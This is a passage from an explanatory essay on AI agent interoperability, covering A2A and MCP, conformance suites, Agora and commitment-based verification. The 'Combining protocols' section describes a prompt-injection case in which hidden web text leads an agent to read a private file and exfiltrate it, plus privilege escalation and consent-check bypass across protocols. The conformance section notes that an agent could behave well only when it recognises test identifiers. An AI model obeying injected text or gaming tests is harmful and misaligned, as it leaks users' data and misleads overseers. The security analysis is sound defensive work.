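| Requirements met, of 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Requirements partly met | 1 | 1 |

The MCP version connected to the other agent and called its tool. The A2A version also had to discover the agent, create a task, follow its state, pass on the artifact and handle completion. But A2A met the one requirement that MCP missed, support for multi-turn conversations. With MCP, the developers would have had to write their own code to keep track of a conversation. MCP does let a server ask the user for input during a call, so "not met" overstates the gap.

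Predoaia and colleagues judged both protocols' support for clarifying questions by reading the specifications, without testing it. They also wrote all the agents themselves, gave them a common goal and fixed the workflow in advance. The study is therefore informative about how much work each protocol takes, but it offers little evidence about strangers such as Alice and EBook. For them, an agreed way to ask a question or refuse a job may be worth some extra code.

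### When two versions meet

A language model can cope with an unexpected phrase, but only if the message reaches it. Ordinary code reads the message's outer structure first and needs exact names. A2A has changed many of these names. In July 2025, version 0.3 moved the Agent Card to a new path. Version 1.0 then replaced the card's single address with a list of interfaces, renamed the operations and changed how a program recognises an object's type. The state "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING".

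The libraries developers rely on changed at different times. The second part of Ghumare's guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, reports that the JavaScript library reached 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification did. Eon was still using version 0.3 when it published its account that August.

EBook can serve both kinds of customer by listing each interface twice, once for each version, and turning on its library's compatibility mode. If it lists only version 1.0, an older client receives an error that identifies the cause. The specification advises clients that need recent features not to fall back automatically to an older version, because they might lose functions without detecting the loss.

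### What the conformance tests check

a2aproject's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* is the official test suite. A builder points it at the address of a running agent, and it sends requests and examines the responses. It needs no source code, so it suits an opaque agent. In April 2026 it still tested version 0.3.0.

The mandatory tests cover the card's required fields, sending messages, and retrieving and cancelling tasks. An agent that fails any of them is not compliant. Other tests cover the capabilities that the card declares. For example, the kit tests whether live updates work only if EBook's card declares them. The developers call declaring a capability that doesn't work "false advertising". If an agent offers several message formats, the kit also checks that they all give equivalent results and the same errors.

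Further tests check robustness, for example with simultaneous requests and unusual characters. An agent reaches the "recommended" level if it passes all the mandatory tests, at least 85% of the capability tests and at least 75% of the quality tests. It can therefore reach that level even if something listed on its card doesn't work.

None of these categories covers whether the agent does its job. An agent that answered every order with a well-formed confirmation for the wrong book could in principle pass them all. The agent under test must also recognise certain message identifiers used by the kit, so that it can keep some test tasks running for a set time. A builder could make the agent behave well only when it saw those identifiers. This matters little if builders are checking their own work, but Alice could not take a pass as proof of how EBook's agent will treat her.

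A second tool, a2aproject's *ITK*, checks whether different A2A libraries and versions work together by passing a single nested instruction along a chain of agents that use different message formats. This is closer to a test of interoperability because it involves several implementations at once, but it still checks only whether the instruction gets through.

MCP's maintainers publish a comparable suite. It acts as a server to test clients and as a client to test servers. It checks, for example, how the two sides open a session and how a client calls a tool. If a tool is supposed to report how many copies EBook has in stock, the suite can check whether the reply has the right form but not whether the number is correct.

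### Who is asking, and where the answer came from

Eon described what it still lacked once it was using A2A daily. Eon's Buzz answers questions about a company's cloud systems, customers and support requests. About twenty specialist agents run inside the same service, so an ordinary function call can reach them. Eon used A2A for agents that had to run elsewhere because they held sensitive credentials, followed a different release schedule or came from a customer's own team.

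A2A lets the calling program log in, but it has no standard place to identify the person behind the question. The remote agent needs to know who asked because the meaning of "active customer" can differ by team and region, and people may see only the data that their role allows. Eon worked around this gap by writing the person's identity into the identifier that groups related messages. The specification discourages clients from inventing such identifiers unless they understand how the server will process them, which Eon does because it owns both the client and the server. Alice and EBook have different owners, so they would need a separate agreement to do the same.

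The other gap was provenance, or where an answer came from. A colleague who reads that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week can't check the figure without knowing how the agent obtained it. A2A didn't carry enough of this information, so Eon wrote an extension to send it with the answer. An A2A extension has its own identifier, and an agent can list it on its card so that clients can opt in. But an extension helps only if the other side supports it. Eon says it would choose A2A again, mainly because it can read an agent's capabilities from the card while the system is running.

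Agent protocols also lack most of the functions that groups of agents need to make decisions together. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined the specifications of five protocols for six functions: admitting and removing members, structured debate, voting, recording dissent, referring decisions to a human, and keeping a tamper-evident record. Each function earned a protocol two points for full support and one for partial support. MCP and A2A each scored 1 out of 12, and the highest score was 2. No protocol supported voting, recording dissent or referring decisions to a human.

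These low scores partly reflect what the researchers chose to look for. None of the five protocols was designed to govern a community, and a customer buying a book from a shop doesn't need a vote. The definitions are also strict. An agent can use A2A's "input required" state to ask a human a question, but Kang and Diponegoro count human escalation as absent because the protocol doesn't define when a decision must be referred to someone with authority. The missing record matters most for Alice, who might have to show what EBook's agent told hers. A2A's extension mechanism could supply all six functions, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet proposed an extension for any of them.

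### Agora: agents that write their own protocols

An earlier proposal, Agora, tried to give agents more precision without asking people to agree on every message beforehand. Samuele Marro, Emanuele La Malfa, Michael Wooldridge and colleagues described it in 2024 in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*.

Two agents in Agora begin by communicating in ordinary language. If they often have the same kind of exchange, their language models negotiate a protocol document, a written description of the messages to use and what they contain. Each model then writes a short program that follows the document, and the programs handle later exchanges without calling the models. If something unexpected happens, the agents can go back to ordinary language. A fingerprint computed from the text identifies each document, so other agents can adopt the same one.

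Alice's first purchase from EBook might take several messages to settle the edition, the postage and the address. By the tenth purchase, Alice's program would send a form with those details filled in, and EBook's program would process it at almost no cost.

The researchers tried this in a simulated network of 100 agents that ran on several language models. The network cost about a fifth as much to run as one whose agents used only ordinary language. Some agents also built on one another's protocols, so an order for food could trigger an order for delivery.

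The saving depends on repetition, because a single purchase would not save enough to make up for the negotiation. The simulated agents were also cooperative and had no reason to slip a clause that favoured them into a document. The fingerprint proves that both agents hold the same text, but not that they interpret it the same way. If the document doesn't specify whether an offer is binding, the two models may write programs that treat offers differently. This disagreement would be harder to notice than one in conversation, because neither model rereads the messages.

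The Agent Network Protocol, one of the five that Kang and Diponegoro examined, has a similar layer for negotiating protocols. A2A and MCP have no such layer. A2A's nearest equivalent is its extensions, but people usually write these, as Eon did, and agents only select from those that exist.

### How widely companies use A2A

The adoption figures seem to contradict each other. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that more than 150 organisations backed A2A, that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud platforms, and that companies in several industries were using it in production.

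In July 2026 Kin Lane looked for Agent Cards on 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer programming interfaces. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports that 20,185 hosts answered and 65 providers served a card, or about 0.3% of the hosts that answered. A smaller check by veda.ng found no cards on 28 large consumer and business domains.

These counts measure different things. An organisation can support a standard without running any agents that use it, and a company can use A2A heavily without publishing a card, because it can give the card directly to partners or list it in a private registry. Large consumer sites have also spent years keeping automated visitors out, so few have much reason to advertise an agent to strangers. The figures suggest that companies use A2A mainly among agents they already know about. It is still rare for an agent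 to find an unfamiliar business on the open web by reading its card, as Alice's agent does with the bookseller.

Lane also graded the 65 cards. Ten passed every check, 14 came close and 41 had a serious structural fault. The grades are less reliable than the count, because Lane meant to test for version 1.0 but used some field names from version 0.3. A card could therefore lose marks for listing "supportedInterfaces", which version 1.0 requires. Fifteen providers were also out of date, still keeping their card at the old path, which current clients don't check.

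Some of the cards that passed led to MCP servers. Lane concludes that companies want a standard file that describes what their agent or service can do, whether or not they intend to support A2A. If so, the Agent Card could outlast A2A, the protocol that introduced it.

### Who maintains the standards

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, in June 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also directs, has hosted A2A since 17 August 2026. A2A's announcement of 27 August lists it there as a "Growth Stage" project. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both main protocols, and no single vendor controls it. Xiong and colleagues think this matters because interoperability needs lasting procedures for new versions, conformance and changes, as well as agreed message formats. They list several questions that the protocols leave open, including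 how to validate Agent Cards in large numbers and how to diagnose a failure when a task's state doesn't explain it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST is not a regulator, so companies could ignore any resulting standards unless a law or a customer required them.

Petrova and colleagues expect further progress to depend more on institutions such as standards bodies, regulators and payment networks than on protocol design. For instance, a payment network could help settle a dispute over whether Alice paid, which A2A leaves entirely to the two agents.

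## Whether agents that each follow the protocol will work together

The builder of Alice's agent can't test it against every bookseller's agent, and some of the agents it will meet don't exist yet. The builder can only check it against the published protocol and hope that the sellers' builders have done the same. In *Verifying the conformance of web services to global interaction protocols*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues hold that such checks are enough, because two programs that each conform to the same protocol will interoperate. Chopra and Singh argued in 2006 that conformance and interoperability are independent, so a designer has to check both. The two groups define conformance differently and make different assumptions about the protocol.

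### Five deviations from a role

An agent follows its role exactly if it has the same possible runs as the role. Few agents do, because their policies add or remove runs. Chopra and Singh describe five common deviations and give example customers, judging whether each one conforms to the protocol and whether it covers the protocol, meaning that it can take any path the protocol offers. Some institutions require coverage. For example, a tax official must report discrepancies to the main office, so an agent in that role must include the reporting path.

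| Deviation | What the agent does to the role's runs | Example customer | Conforms | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Leaves some out | Pays only after the book arrives | Yes | No |
| Broadening | Keeps them all and adds others | Sometimes sends a reminder | Yes | Yes |
| Lengthening | Replaces a run with a longer version | Always sends a reminder before delivery | Yes | Yes |
| Shortening | Ends a run early | Keeps the book and never pays | No | No |
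| Gating | Waits for an extra message before going on | Asks about the warranty and pays only after an answer | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts depend on comparing runs. One run subsumes another if it passes through the same sets of commitments in the same order, whatever else happens in between. As before, c_B is EBook's conditional commitment, c_A is Alice's, and c_UA is her unconditional debt.

| Run | Commitments in force, state by state |
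|---|---|
| Protocol, delivery first | none → none → c_B → c_B and c_A → c_UA → none |
| Customer sends a reminder | none → none → c_B → c_B and c_A → c_B and c_A → c_UA → none |
| Customer never pays | none → none → c_B → c_B and c_A → c_UA |

The reminder only repeats a state, so the second run subsumes the first. The third run stops before reaching the state where nobody owes anything. An agent conforms if each of its runs subsumes some run of the protocol. It covers the protocol if, for each run of the protocol, the agent has a run that subsumes it.

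The formal definitions need some repair before they give these results. As printed, the formula for conformance requires a run to subsume every run of the protocol. No run can do this, because delivery and payment would each have to come first. According to the accompanying explanation, subsuming one run of the protocol is enough. Comparing states only by their commitments is also too coarse. When a customer rejects an offer, the commitments in successive states are none, none, c_B and none. A completed sale passes through all of these in order, so it subsumes a rejection, and a merchant that can't process rejections would still count as covering the protocol. Chopra and Singh let the designer choose how to compare states, so a finer comparison could fix this.

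### Eight merchants

To show that the three properties are independent, Chopra and Singh use a version of the protocol in which delivery must come before payment. They pair each of eight merchants with a customer that follows its role.

| Merchant | Conforms | Covers | Interoperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its role | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Also waits for feedback after the payment | Yes | Yes | No |
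| Has no path for a rejection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Waits for feedback and has no path for a rejection | Yes | No | No |
| May also send free goods | No | Yes | Yes |
| May also expect payment for goods nobody ordered | No | Yes | No |
| May send free goods and has no path for a rejection | No | No | Yes |
| Only expects payment for goods nobody ordered | No | No | No |

Every combination occurs, so none of the properties follows from the other two. However, the merchant with no path for a rejection is a doubtful example of an agent that interoperates, because its customer may reject the offer, and the merchant will then wait for an acceptance that never comes. Chopra and Singh's *Interoperation in Protocol Enactment* describes a similar pair that fails the test because one agent can send either of two messages and the other can receive only one. A merchant that never reports a book as unavailable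 would be a better example, because it leaves out only a message it would have sent itself.

This doesn't affect the main result. The merchant that waits for feedback has delivered everything it owes and can take every path in the protocol, yet it gets stuck when it deals with a customer that follows the protocol exactly.

### Liveness and safety

Singh and Chopra divide interoperability into three parts. Liveness means the interaction keeps making progress, safety means it never enters a bad state, and alignment means debtor and creditor agree about which commitments are in force.

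Liveness fails when Alice's and EBook's agents each insist that the other go first, and under the 2006 definition it can fail even if neither insists. Chopra and Singh find that a customer and a merchant do not interoperate even when both follow the original purchase protocol exactly. Once the customer has accepted, either may move next, and the protocol does not prevent both from waiting.

*Interoperation in Protocol Enactment* shows that whether two agents interoperate also depends on how they read their messages. If an agent that finds its mailbox empty eventually tries another permitted move, one of the two will pay or ship, and the sale goes through. If reading instead stops an agent until a message arrives, the agents may both choose to read and then wait forever. Two agents that must each receive something before acting are stuck in either case. To decide whether two agents interoperate,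 an analyst therefore needs to know how the messages travel and how the agents read them, as well as how the agents are designed.

Safety fails if an agent receives a message it isn't ready for. For example, a buyer may expect the seller's confirmation before the shipper's notice but receive them in the opposite order, which leaves it in a state its builder never defined. An A2A client that uses version 0.3 names with a version 1.0 agent causes the same kind of failure.

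Whether the customer who sends reminders can work with a merchant depends on how the merchant handles messages it doesn't recognise. Chopra and Singh count this customer as interoperable with an ordinary merchant because the merchant can ignore such messages. If they crashed the merchant's program, a reminder would cause a safety failure.

### Messages that cross in transit

Two agents can be perfectly aligned and still be stuck waiting for each other, because they may agree that each will act only after the other has. Agents can also exchange messages smoothly but disagree about what they owe. Chopra's doctoral thesis, *Commitment Alignment*, gives an example in which a seller repeats an offer just as the buyer rejects it.

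| Step | EBook's agent | Alice's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends the offer | Receives the offer |
| 2 | Sends the offer again | Sends a rejection |
| 3 | Receives the rejection | Receives the repeated offer |
| Conclusion | No offer is in force | An offer is in force |

Both agents work correctly and give each message the same meaning, but they see the messages in different orders. If Alice now pays, she will expect a book that EBook doesn't think it owes. Alice might also pay $12 while EBook's cancellation of the offer is on its way to her. Each would then regard the other's message as too late.

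Agents are aligned if, whenever a creditor concludes that a debtor owes it something, the debtor concludes the same. If EBook believes it owes Alice a book and she doesn't expect one, the disagreement is harmless and doesn't count as misalignment. Chopra applies the test only when no messages are in transit, because otherwise Alice and EBook would count as misaligned every time a payment was on its way.

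One remedy is to require an acknowledgement before any change takes effect. Chopra rejects this because EBook would then need Alice's approval to cancel its own offer. Instead, the thesis changes how agents work out what is in force. Three of its principles deal with repeated and crossing messages:

- Creating a commitment has no effect if the same commitment, or a stronger one, has held before.
- A release or cancellation removes the commitment and every weaker one, unless a strictly stronger one is in force.
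- After a release or cancellation, agents treat the commitment and every weaker one as having held before, even if they never saw it created.

Under the first of these, the repeated offer in step 3 has no effect on Alice's agent, which has already seen and rejected the same commitment, so both agents now conclude that no offer is in force. When a payment and a cancellation cross in transit, EBook's agent recreates the commitment to deliver once the late payment arrives.

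Agents must also pass on vital information. Suppose Alice has promised to meet Bob at the lake if the sky is clear. Bob can see that it is, but Alice is in a basement and can't. Bob has to tell her before it makes sense to ask whether they agree about her commitment.

Chopra proves that agents that follow all the principles stay aligned, provided that no messages get lost and each pair's messages arrive in the order sent. Under these principles, however, EBook can't renew a rejected offer by repeating it. It has to change something, such as a reference number or a deadline, so that the new offer is a different commitment.

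### Different readings of an offer

Agents can disagree even when every message arrives instantly. *Constitutive Interoperability* (Chopra and Singh, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of rule in an agent's specification. Constitutive rules define what a message counts as, such as a rule that raising a hand in an auction counts as a bid. Regulative rules limit when an agent may act, such as a rule against bidding after the auctioneer has declared a winner. EBook's rule that payment comes first is regulative, while its rule about whether an offer binds it is constitutive.

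The table applies their examples to Alice and EBook. In the last two rows, EBook sells the book only to adults.

| Alice's agent assumes | EBook's agent assumes | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| The offer promises the book for payment | The offer promises the book and a receipt for payment | Yes |
| The offer promises the book for payment | The offer promises only a receipt for payment | No |
| Cash counts as payment | Only a credit card payment counts | No |
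| A card payment pays, and a birth date proves her age | A card payment does both | Yes |
| A card payment does both | A card payment pays, and a birth date proves her age | No |

The agents don't have to interpret every message identically. In the first row, EBook owes Alice more than she expects. In the fourth, she expects the book only after sending both the payment and her birth date, and by then EBook already considers itself bound. But in the last row, she expects the book as soon as she pays by card, while EBook is still waiting for her birth date.

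Chopra and Singh give a procedure for finding such problems in advance. For each commitment that a creditor might claim, it checks three things:

1. The debtor reads the same message as creating that commitment or a stronger one.
2. The debtor recognises every way in which the creditor thinks it can meet the condition.
3. The creditor recognises every way in which the debtor thinks it can fulfil the commitment.

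They prove that two agents pass if and only if they would always agree about their commitments. The proof covers only pairs of agents, and only commitments that nobody cancels, releases or transfers.

The procedure suits opaque agents better than most methods of analysis do. Applying it to EBook's agent requires knowing how the agent interprets each message, but not its policy or program. EBook could publish those interpretations without revealing the lowest price it would accept. The banks that used the same three foreign-exchange messages in different ways could have compared their interpretations this way before trading. Agents that rely on language models to interpret free text usually have no such list of interpretations to compare.

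### Operable protocols

When two conforming agents fail to work together, the problem may be in the protocol. Singh and Chopra call a protocol operable if the roles it specifies are interoperable. For example, a protocol may not be operable if it requires a role to react to an event that the role can't observe.

The paper compares two purchase protocols. The flexible one allows payment before or after delivery. A buyer who pays only after delivery and a seller who ships only after payment both conform to it, but together they deadlock, so the protocol is not operable for liveness. The prepaid protocol requires payment before delivery, so the same seller conforms but the buyer doesn't. Any buyer and seller that do conform to the prepaid protocol will make progress and receive only messages they are ready for.

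The two agents get stuck under either protocol. But under the prepaid protocol, testing each agent alone reveals the problem before they meet, and the buyer's builder knows what to change. However, the prepaid protocol also excludes buyers and sellers who would have traded on other terms.

Chopra and Singh suggest treating a protocol that doesn't settle who goes first as unfinished. The agents or their designers then negotiate the missing part. For example, before ordering, Alice's agent could ask EBook's agent whether EBook ships first. This preserves the flexibility, but conforming to the published protocol then guarantees progress only if the agents can agree.

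### The case for testing agents one at a time

In *A Priori Conformance Verification for Guaranteeing Interoperability in Open Environments*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues set out a test meant to guarantee interoperability in advance. Each builder compares its own agent with the role the agent will play, without needing to see the other agents. Baldoni and colleagues represent roles and agents as finite-state machines and judge four basic differences between an agent and its role as follows.

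| Compared with its role, the agent can | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send an extra message | Fails | The receiver may not be able to handle it |
| Send fewer messages | Passes | The receiver can handle all those that remain |
| Receive an extra message | Passes | No conforming agent will send it |
| Receive fewer messages | Fails | A conforming agent may send one of those missing |

An agent must also be able to finish any conversation that its role could finish. A simpler test that compares only the possible message sequences gives wrong answers because it ignores when an agent makes its choices. Another simpler test, which requires the choices to match exactly, would wrongly fail an agent for leaving out a message it was free not to send.

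Baldoni and colleagues count agents as interoperable only if they produce a conversation that is legal under the protocol. Putting the agent in place of its role and checking that the conversation ends isn't enough to show this either. Suppose EBook's role is to read an order from Alice and then a confirmation from her bank. A replacement agent that reads the bank's message first will finish successfully, but the conversation won't follow the order that the protocol prescribes.

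The guarantee assumes that every other agent has passed the same test. It also assumes that, in the protocol itself, each role can handle any message another role can send it, the conversation can end from any point, and the sender chooses which message comes next. If either Alice may pay or EBook may ship next, neither of them controls the choice, and a rule that lets each agent omit messages it might have sent could leave both waiting. The guarantee is therefore safest for protocols that specify whose turn it is.

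Under these rules, the customer who sends reminders and the one who asks about a warranty both fail, because each sends an extra message. Chopra and Singh object that this excludes too many useful agents. They were criticizing an earlier version of the test, in *Verification of protocol conformance and agent interoperability* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2006), but their objection applies equally to this one.

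Chopra and Singh have a good point about the reminder, and a designer could address it with a rule that agents ignore messages they don't recognise. For the warranty question, the stricter test detects a real problem that Chopra and Singh leave to a separate interoperability check. That check requires a model of both agents, which the builder of one agent won't have if the other is opaque.

### Replacing one agent with another

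Such a guarantee is most useful when an agent changes. If EBook replaces its agent with another that conforms to the same role, Alice's agent should still be able to deal with it, a property called substitutability. Singh and Chopra object that earlier work either considers only two parties or fails to preserve interoperability when one conforming agent replaces another. They are criticizing the work of Baldoni and colleagues and stuck-free conformance, a related test that Cédric Fournet, Tony Hoare and two colleagues proposed in 2004. A group of agents is stuck-free if, from any point it reaches, communication can continue until every party has finished.

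Singh and Chopra do not give a counterexample or say which half of the objection applies to which work. The limit to two parties can't apply to *A Priori Conformance Verification*, which allows any finite number of roles.

The two groups then made the issue more precise in a joint paper, *Choice, Interoperability, and Conformance in Interaction Protocols and Service Choreographies* (Baldoni, Baroglio, Chopra, Singh and colleagues, 2009). They accept that the usual tests allow safe replacement as long as the sender chooses what to send, but point out that sometimes the receiver chooses. In their example, a sensor posts its latest reading and those from five and ten minutes ago, and a monitor decides which one to read.

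Under the older rule, a new monitor that can also read data from twenty minutes ago would pass, because it can receive more than its role requires. But the monitor may choose the twenty-minute-old data, which the sensor doesn't supply, and the interaction then fails. The joint paper therefore separates making a choice from sending a message. The party that leads a choice may safely have fewer options than its role specifies, and the party that follows may safely have more.

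The joint paper settles much of the dispute about message order. It defines conformance so that replacing an agent with a conformant one preserves interoperability, as the Turin group intended, and it allows for choices that the earlier tests left out. But it assumes that sending and receiving happen together, so messages can't cross in transit. It also leaves out commitments, so two agents could pass its test and still disagree about whether an offer is binding.

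### Combining protocols

A purchase may use one protocol for the order, another for payment and a third for delivery. *Interoperability Guidelines*, from the standards organisation OASIS, lists ten common mistakes, including treating a combination of two specifications as just their sum and expecting a conformance clause to fix everything. The guarantee of progress from session types can also fail when protocols are combined, because two sound conversations can block each other when a program interleaves them.

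Recent studies of AI agent protocols look for similar failures in security. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, state the principle of composition safety, which requires that security properties that hold for each protocol still hold when a shared component connects the protocols. They searched formal models of five protocol combinations for violations, and 20 of 21 checks failed. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, extended the work to eight combinations, where 30 of 43 checks failed.

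In an attack described by the security company Snyk, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The agent fetches the page through one MCP server, and hidden text on the page contains an instruction to open a private file through another. The agent opens the file, then uses the first server to send the contents to the attacker. Every message is well formed and each server performs a normal operation, but neither server is responsible for stopping web text from triggering access to a private file.

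When MCP and A2A were combined, the model checker found that a malicious tool result could pass through the program connecting them and lead an A2A agent to gain more authority than it had been given. Neither protocol's records would show the whole sequence. An agent could also avoid a consent check in one protocol by sending the same operation through another that has none. Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol they studied assigns responsibility for the connection.

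Unlike the deadlock between Alice and EBook, these results assume an attacker, and many of the checks test for protections that the protocols never promised. In the MCP and A2A example, the researchers had also found weaknesses in each protocol separately, so the example doesn't show that two sound protocols can become unsound together. The models are small, and the researchers confirmed only some of the combined failures by running real software. A failed check shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how often it happens.

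The studies are still strong evidence against testing protocols only one at a time. If Alice's agent passes one test for MCP and another for A2A, neither test covers the code that carries information between the two protocols.

### Concessions and a deciding test

Under belief-based definitions, agents can be sincere and still make no progress. Alice's and EBook's agents can both truthfully announce that they intend to trade, and then wait. Judging agents by message order can guarantee progress, but only for operable protocols, and the guarantee doesn't cover what an offer commits anyone to. Under commitment-based definitions, agents may agree about every commitment without ever completing a sale, so somebody still has to decide who acts first.

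A thin interface such as A2A doesn't specify the order of the steps in a purchase or what they mean. Language models could plausibly detect when they are stuck and find a way out, for example by agreeing that the buyer will pay half in advance, but the official A2A tests don't check for this.

To test directly whether such agents work together, organisers would give several builders only the published protocol. Each builder would test its own agent alone, and the organisers would then pair every buyer with every seller. They would delay some messages and occasionally replace an agent with another that had also passed its builder's test. At the end of each run, with no messages in transit, they would ask each agent what it owed and what it was owed.

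The organisers would count the runs that got stuck, the messages that a receiver couldn't handle, and the debts that a creditor claimed but the debtor didn't recognise. If conformance is enough for agents to work together, all three counts should be zero. If most failures were disagreements about debts, better tests of message order wouldn't help, and builders would need to publish what their agents take each message to mean.

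Xiong and colleagues call for test suites, interoperability events and certification, so that "A2A-compatible" means agents behave compatibly and don't merely use similar syntax. An interoperability event could include this experiment. If the agents run on language models, the organisers would have to repeat each pairing many times, because the same two agents might resolve a deadlock in one run and not in the next.

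## What an observer can establish about an agent whose workings are hidden

The organisers of an interoperability event can stop the agents and ask each one what it owes. Alice can't do this to EBook. She has the messages her agent sent and received, and she can see whether a book arrives. The second question that divides the four views is how much she can conclude from this evidence.

Singh and Chopra hold that observing an agent is enough to verify its compliance in particular runs, but not to prove that it complies in general. Even for a single run, how much of the necessary evidence a record of messages contains depends on how agents are judged. If they are judged by their beliefs, the record is of little use, because checking sincerity requires the source code. If they are judged by the order of their messages, the record contains everything an observer needs. If they are judged by their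 commitments, the observer also needs facts such as whether the book arrived. An A2A record mostly contains what EBook's agent reported about its own work, including that the task is complete.

### What a finite record can refute

Alice's record covers a limited period, and this affects some expectations more than others.

| Expectation | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
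| EBook never charges Alice more than $12 | One charge of $13 | Nothing, as long as they keep trading |
| Alice pays for the book | Nothing, because she may still pay | Her payment |
| Alice pays within 7 days of delivery | The seventh day ends without a payment | A payment within the 7 days |
| EBook gives every customer the same price | A different price for another customer, which Alice doesn't see | Nothing that Alice sees |

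The second row has no deadline, so EBook can learn that Alice has complied but, as Singh and Chopra point out, it can't learn that she hasn't. But if Alice has the book and her agent announces that she will never pay, EBook doesn't have to wait.

The deadline should also refer to an event that the creditor can observe. Suppose Alice has to send the money within seven days and it reaches EBook on the ninth day. EBook can't tell whether Alice or her bank was late. If the money instead has to arrive within seven days, EBook knows that Alice has violated the commitment, although she carries the risk of a slow bank.

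### Transparent protocols

A protocol is transparent if each role can verify whether its debtors comply. Alice's ordinary purchase is transparent once both commitments have deadlines, because she can see whether the book arrives on time and EBook can see whether the payment does.

An observer may not see the evidence of compliance when a third party is involved. Suppose Alice buys the book as a surprise for her brother, and EBook commits to getting it to him by 10 May if she pays. The table shows two possible protocols.

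| Step | Without a report | With a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice orders the book and pays EBook | Alice orders the book and pays EBook |
| 2 | EBook sends the book to her brother | EBook sends the book to her brother |
| 3 | | On 11 May, her brother tells Alice whether it came |

The first protocol is not transparent, because Alice receives the same messages whether or not EBook ships the book, and her brother won't complain about a present he doesn't know about. The second may spoil the surprise, but it is transparent as long as her brother reports truthfully.

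If Alice's brother doesn't report at all, she learns that he has broken his commitment to her, but nothing about EBook. A designer could avoid this by having EBook commit to giving Alice, by 10 May, a receipt signed by her brother. She could then check for the receipt herself, but EBook would be in violation if her brother took the book and refused to sign.

A designer can assess transparency from the protocol alone, without knowing how any agent works. For each commitment, the designer checks whether the creditor will always learn if it was met. Singh and Chopra left a practical algorithm for this check to future research.

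### Checking commitments from one party's messages

In *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* (1999), Venkatraman and Singh showed how a participant could check compliance while agents are running. Model checkers usually need a program's design, which vendors may treat as a trade secret, so Venkatraman and Singh build the model from the messages of one run. If that run violates a commitment, the agent's design doesn't respect the protocol. The method can't prove that a design is sound, because an agent that complies in one run may still misbehave under other circumstances.

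An observer first has to put the messages in order, although the agents share no clock. The method uses vector clocks, which are lists of counters with one counter for each agent:

1. All counters start at 0.
2. An agent adds 1 to its own counter whenever it sends or receives a message.
3. It attaches the whole list to every message it sends.
4. An agent that receives a message first raises each of its counters to the value in the message, if that value is higher, and then adds 1 to its own.

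One message precedes another if none of its counters is higher than the other's and at least one is lower. If each has a counter higher than the other's, neither sender could have known of the other message.

Venkatraman and Singh illustrate this with a fish market. An auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish, and bidders answer yes or no. If exactly one bidder says yes, that bidder gets the fish. The auctioneer lowers the price if nobody says yes and raises it if several do. In the run below, the counters belong to the auctioneer, bidder 1 and bidder 2, in that order.

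| Message | Timestamp | Does bidder 1 see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Auctioneer to bidder 1: 50 | [1,0,0] | Yes |
| Auctioneer to bidder 2: 50 | [2,0,0] | No |
| Bidder 1 to auctioneer: no | [1,2,0] | Yes |
| Bidder 2 to auctioneer: no | [2,0,2] | No |
| Auctioneer to bidder 1: 40 | [5,2,2] | Yes |
| Auctioneer to bidder 2: 40 | [6,2,2] | No |
| Bidder 1 to auctioneer: yes | [5,4,2] | Yes |

The auctioneer then hands over the fish, and bidder 1 pays. The timestamps show that neither refusal came before the other and that both came before the new price. When bidder 1 receives the price of 40, the last counter shows that bidder 2 has been active, but not what bidder 2 answered.

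The observer next works out the commitments. An auctioneer who announces a price commits to supplying the fish if exactly one bidder accepts. A bidder who says yes commits to paying if the fish arrives. Two further rules release the auctioneer if several bidders accept, and release the bidder if the fish has gone bad.

Suppose bidder 1 says yes and then backs out. The auctioneer is the creditor of that commitment and has seen both messages, so it can establish the violation immediately.

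Suppose bidder 1 says yes but receives no fish, and the auctioneer announces a higher price. The auctioneer may be cheating, or bidder 2 may also have said yes, which would release the auctioneer from having to sell to bidder 1. Bidder 1 can't tell which, because it didn't see bidder 2's answer. The two bidders can find out by pooling their records. In a traditional fish market they wouldn't need to, because everyone shouts and any listener can collect all the evidence. Online bidders would have to give up some privacy to make all the evidence available.

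Transferring a commitment could also leave a creditor uninformed, so the method requires extra messages. If EBook delegates an order to a wholesaler, it must tell both the wholesaler and Alice. If Alice assigns her claim to her brother, she must tell both him and EBook. If EBook delivers to Alice before it receives her notice, she must pass the delivery on to her brother.

Under these rules, Venkatraman and Singh prove that a creditor always sees the message that creates a commitment and the one that resolves it. They also prove that a check based on one agent's messages gives the same result as a check based on everyone's, if that agent has seen all the commitments involved. Agents can delete resolved commitments, which keeps the records small.

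The proofs assume that every message arrives and that nobody forges a timestamp. Suppose EBook reads Alice's acceptance and then withdraws its offer. An accurate timestamp would show that EBook had already received her message. EBook could forge the timestamp by leaving out her latest counter, making it look as if the two messages had crossed in transit. Vector clocks record only the order of events, so checking a seven-day deadline also requires ordinary clocks.

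Even if Alice is certain that EBook broke a commitment, she may have to convince somebody else. Venkatraman and Singh suggest that whoever penalises violations may require certified logs from the agents. A2A doesn't provide these. According to Kang and Diponegoro, its Traceability extension labels related events so that people can follow a task across systems, but it doesn't make the log tamper-evident. Xiong and colleagues expect companies to need fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees.

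### Testing a black box

All these checks concern past runs. Before she spends any money, Alice would like to know how EBook's agent will behave. She could send it trial orders and watch what it does, a method known as black-box testing.

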